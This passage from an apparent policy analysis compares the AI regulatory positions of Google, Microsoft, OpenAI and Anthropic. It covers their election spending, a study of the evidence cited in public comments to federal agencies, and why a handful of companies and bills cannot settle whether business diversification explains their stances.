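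The companies differ more sharply in election spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy individuals, including Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Neither Google nor Microsoft is among the donors it singles out. One of the largest groups, Leading the Future, campaigned to defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). Diversification may help explain the difference between the companies, but it doesn't keep a company out of elections, since Meta, which relies on advertising, also launched two political groups of its own.

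### Academic studies

Researchers have studied the industry's influence on AI policy, but mostly without comparing companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about which policy outcomes would count as regulatory capture and how companies might bring them about. Such interviews can identify channels of influence, but they can't measure how much any company used them.

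Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used much more evidence. They collected public comments on 40 requests or proposed rules about AI from ten federal agencies, including only requests and rules to which the government later responded. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments after removing mass campaigns, attachments shorter than two pages and files without readable text. They then used language models to find every source the comments cited, and sorted the sources into research, legal material, government documents and websites.

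Comments from businesses cited less evidence than other comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. A small group of organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone by burying them in technical information.

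The study is careful, but it addresses a narrower question than whether Google and Microsoft behave differently from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers put all four companies in a single business category, along with every start-up and bank that commented. They counted citations, not positions, so a company that asked for the repeal of every state law without citing anything would be recorded only as a commenter with little evidence. In a test, about 18% of the citing sentences their extraction method found were wrong, and it missed about 10% of the real ones. The method is good enough to compare groups of hundreds of comments, but a poor basis for judging one company from a handful.

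Critics often say that regulators depend on frontier developers for technical facts, and Google could use the same argument to support giving industry seats on FARO's board. The study makes that dependence less likely, because businesses were not the main suppliers of research, at least in formal comments. They may supply more in private meetings, where their contributions aren't counted.

### Other explanations

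A company's place in the race to build better models explains some of these positions. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI had the leading model, and both it and Microsoft wanted licences. Google was trying to catch up and did not want them. By 2026 Google had leading models too, and it proposed a regulator. But OpenAI was still among the leaders when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and when Altman called prior approval disastrous in 2025.

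Whether a rule came from Washington or a state accounts for more cases. Google opposed state bills in 2024 and 2026 and proposed federal systems in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI also said that states shouldn't regulate frontier models, and opposed the laws in California and Massachusetts. Its support for legislation in Illinois partly fits this pattern, because the company now treats similar state laws as a step towards a national standard, an approach that Lehane calls "reverse federalism". A single national rule is convenient for any company that sells across the country, diversified or not, and it is easy to prefer one when Congress isn't about to pass it.

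The content of the rule probably matters most. Anthropic's view of SB 1047 changed within weeks, after Wiener amended the bill, while its business stayed the same. OpenAI backed procedural audits in Illinois and fought substantive ones in Massachusetts. Google proposed procedural audits for the near future and put off substantive ones. Google and OpenAI split from Anthropic over American proposals that would have let an outsider judge a model or a court judge a developer's care. None of the four companies is known to have opposed in its own name a state law that mainly required it to publish its safety plan and follow it.

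A company's other businesses may still affect the details of its position, such as the absence of fines from Google's paper. Alphabet has more to lose than Anthropic from fines based on worldwide revenue, which gives Google a good reason to leave them out, but Google hasn't said that was why.

### Why the comparison can't settle the question

There are too few companies and rules to tell whether being diversified explains the positions. If Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each tossed a coin to decide whether to support a bill, there would be 16 possible results. Two of them would put the diversified companies on one side and the model-only developers on the other, so a perfect split on one bill would happen by chance one time in eight. Several such splits would be more convincing, but a company's position on one bill is usually related to its position on the last, so eight rules aren't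 eight independent tests.

The companies aren't independent of one another either. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic. They also share lobbying firms. According to Issue One, 30 of the 307 lobbyists that six large technology companies employed in early 2026 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

Evidence of private lobbying could change several entries in the table of positions. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) claims that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have all pushed for a complete ban on state AI laws. Public documents support at least part of this claim for Google and OpenAI, but the evidence for Microsoft and Amazon is one newspaper report about lobbyists acting for them. If the claim is right, the diversified companies were more united than their public statements suggest, though OpenAI would have shared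 their position.

Many of the statements also didn't bind the companies to anything. Microsoft's licensing proposal never came to a vote, FARO doesn't exist, and nobody can enforce the White House accord. An executive who praises a regulator that Congress is unlikely to create gives up nothing, even if he means it. Signing the EU code did commit companies to specific duties under a law with large fines, but all five companies in the table signed it.

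A good test would need a bill with a fixed text, real penalties, and duties on both developers and cloud hosts, and all five companies would have to take a position on it. SB 1047 came closest. It would have put direct duties on Google, Microsoft and Amazon as hosts, but of the three only Google registered a position.
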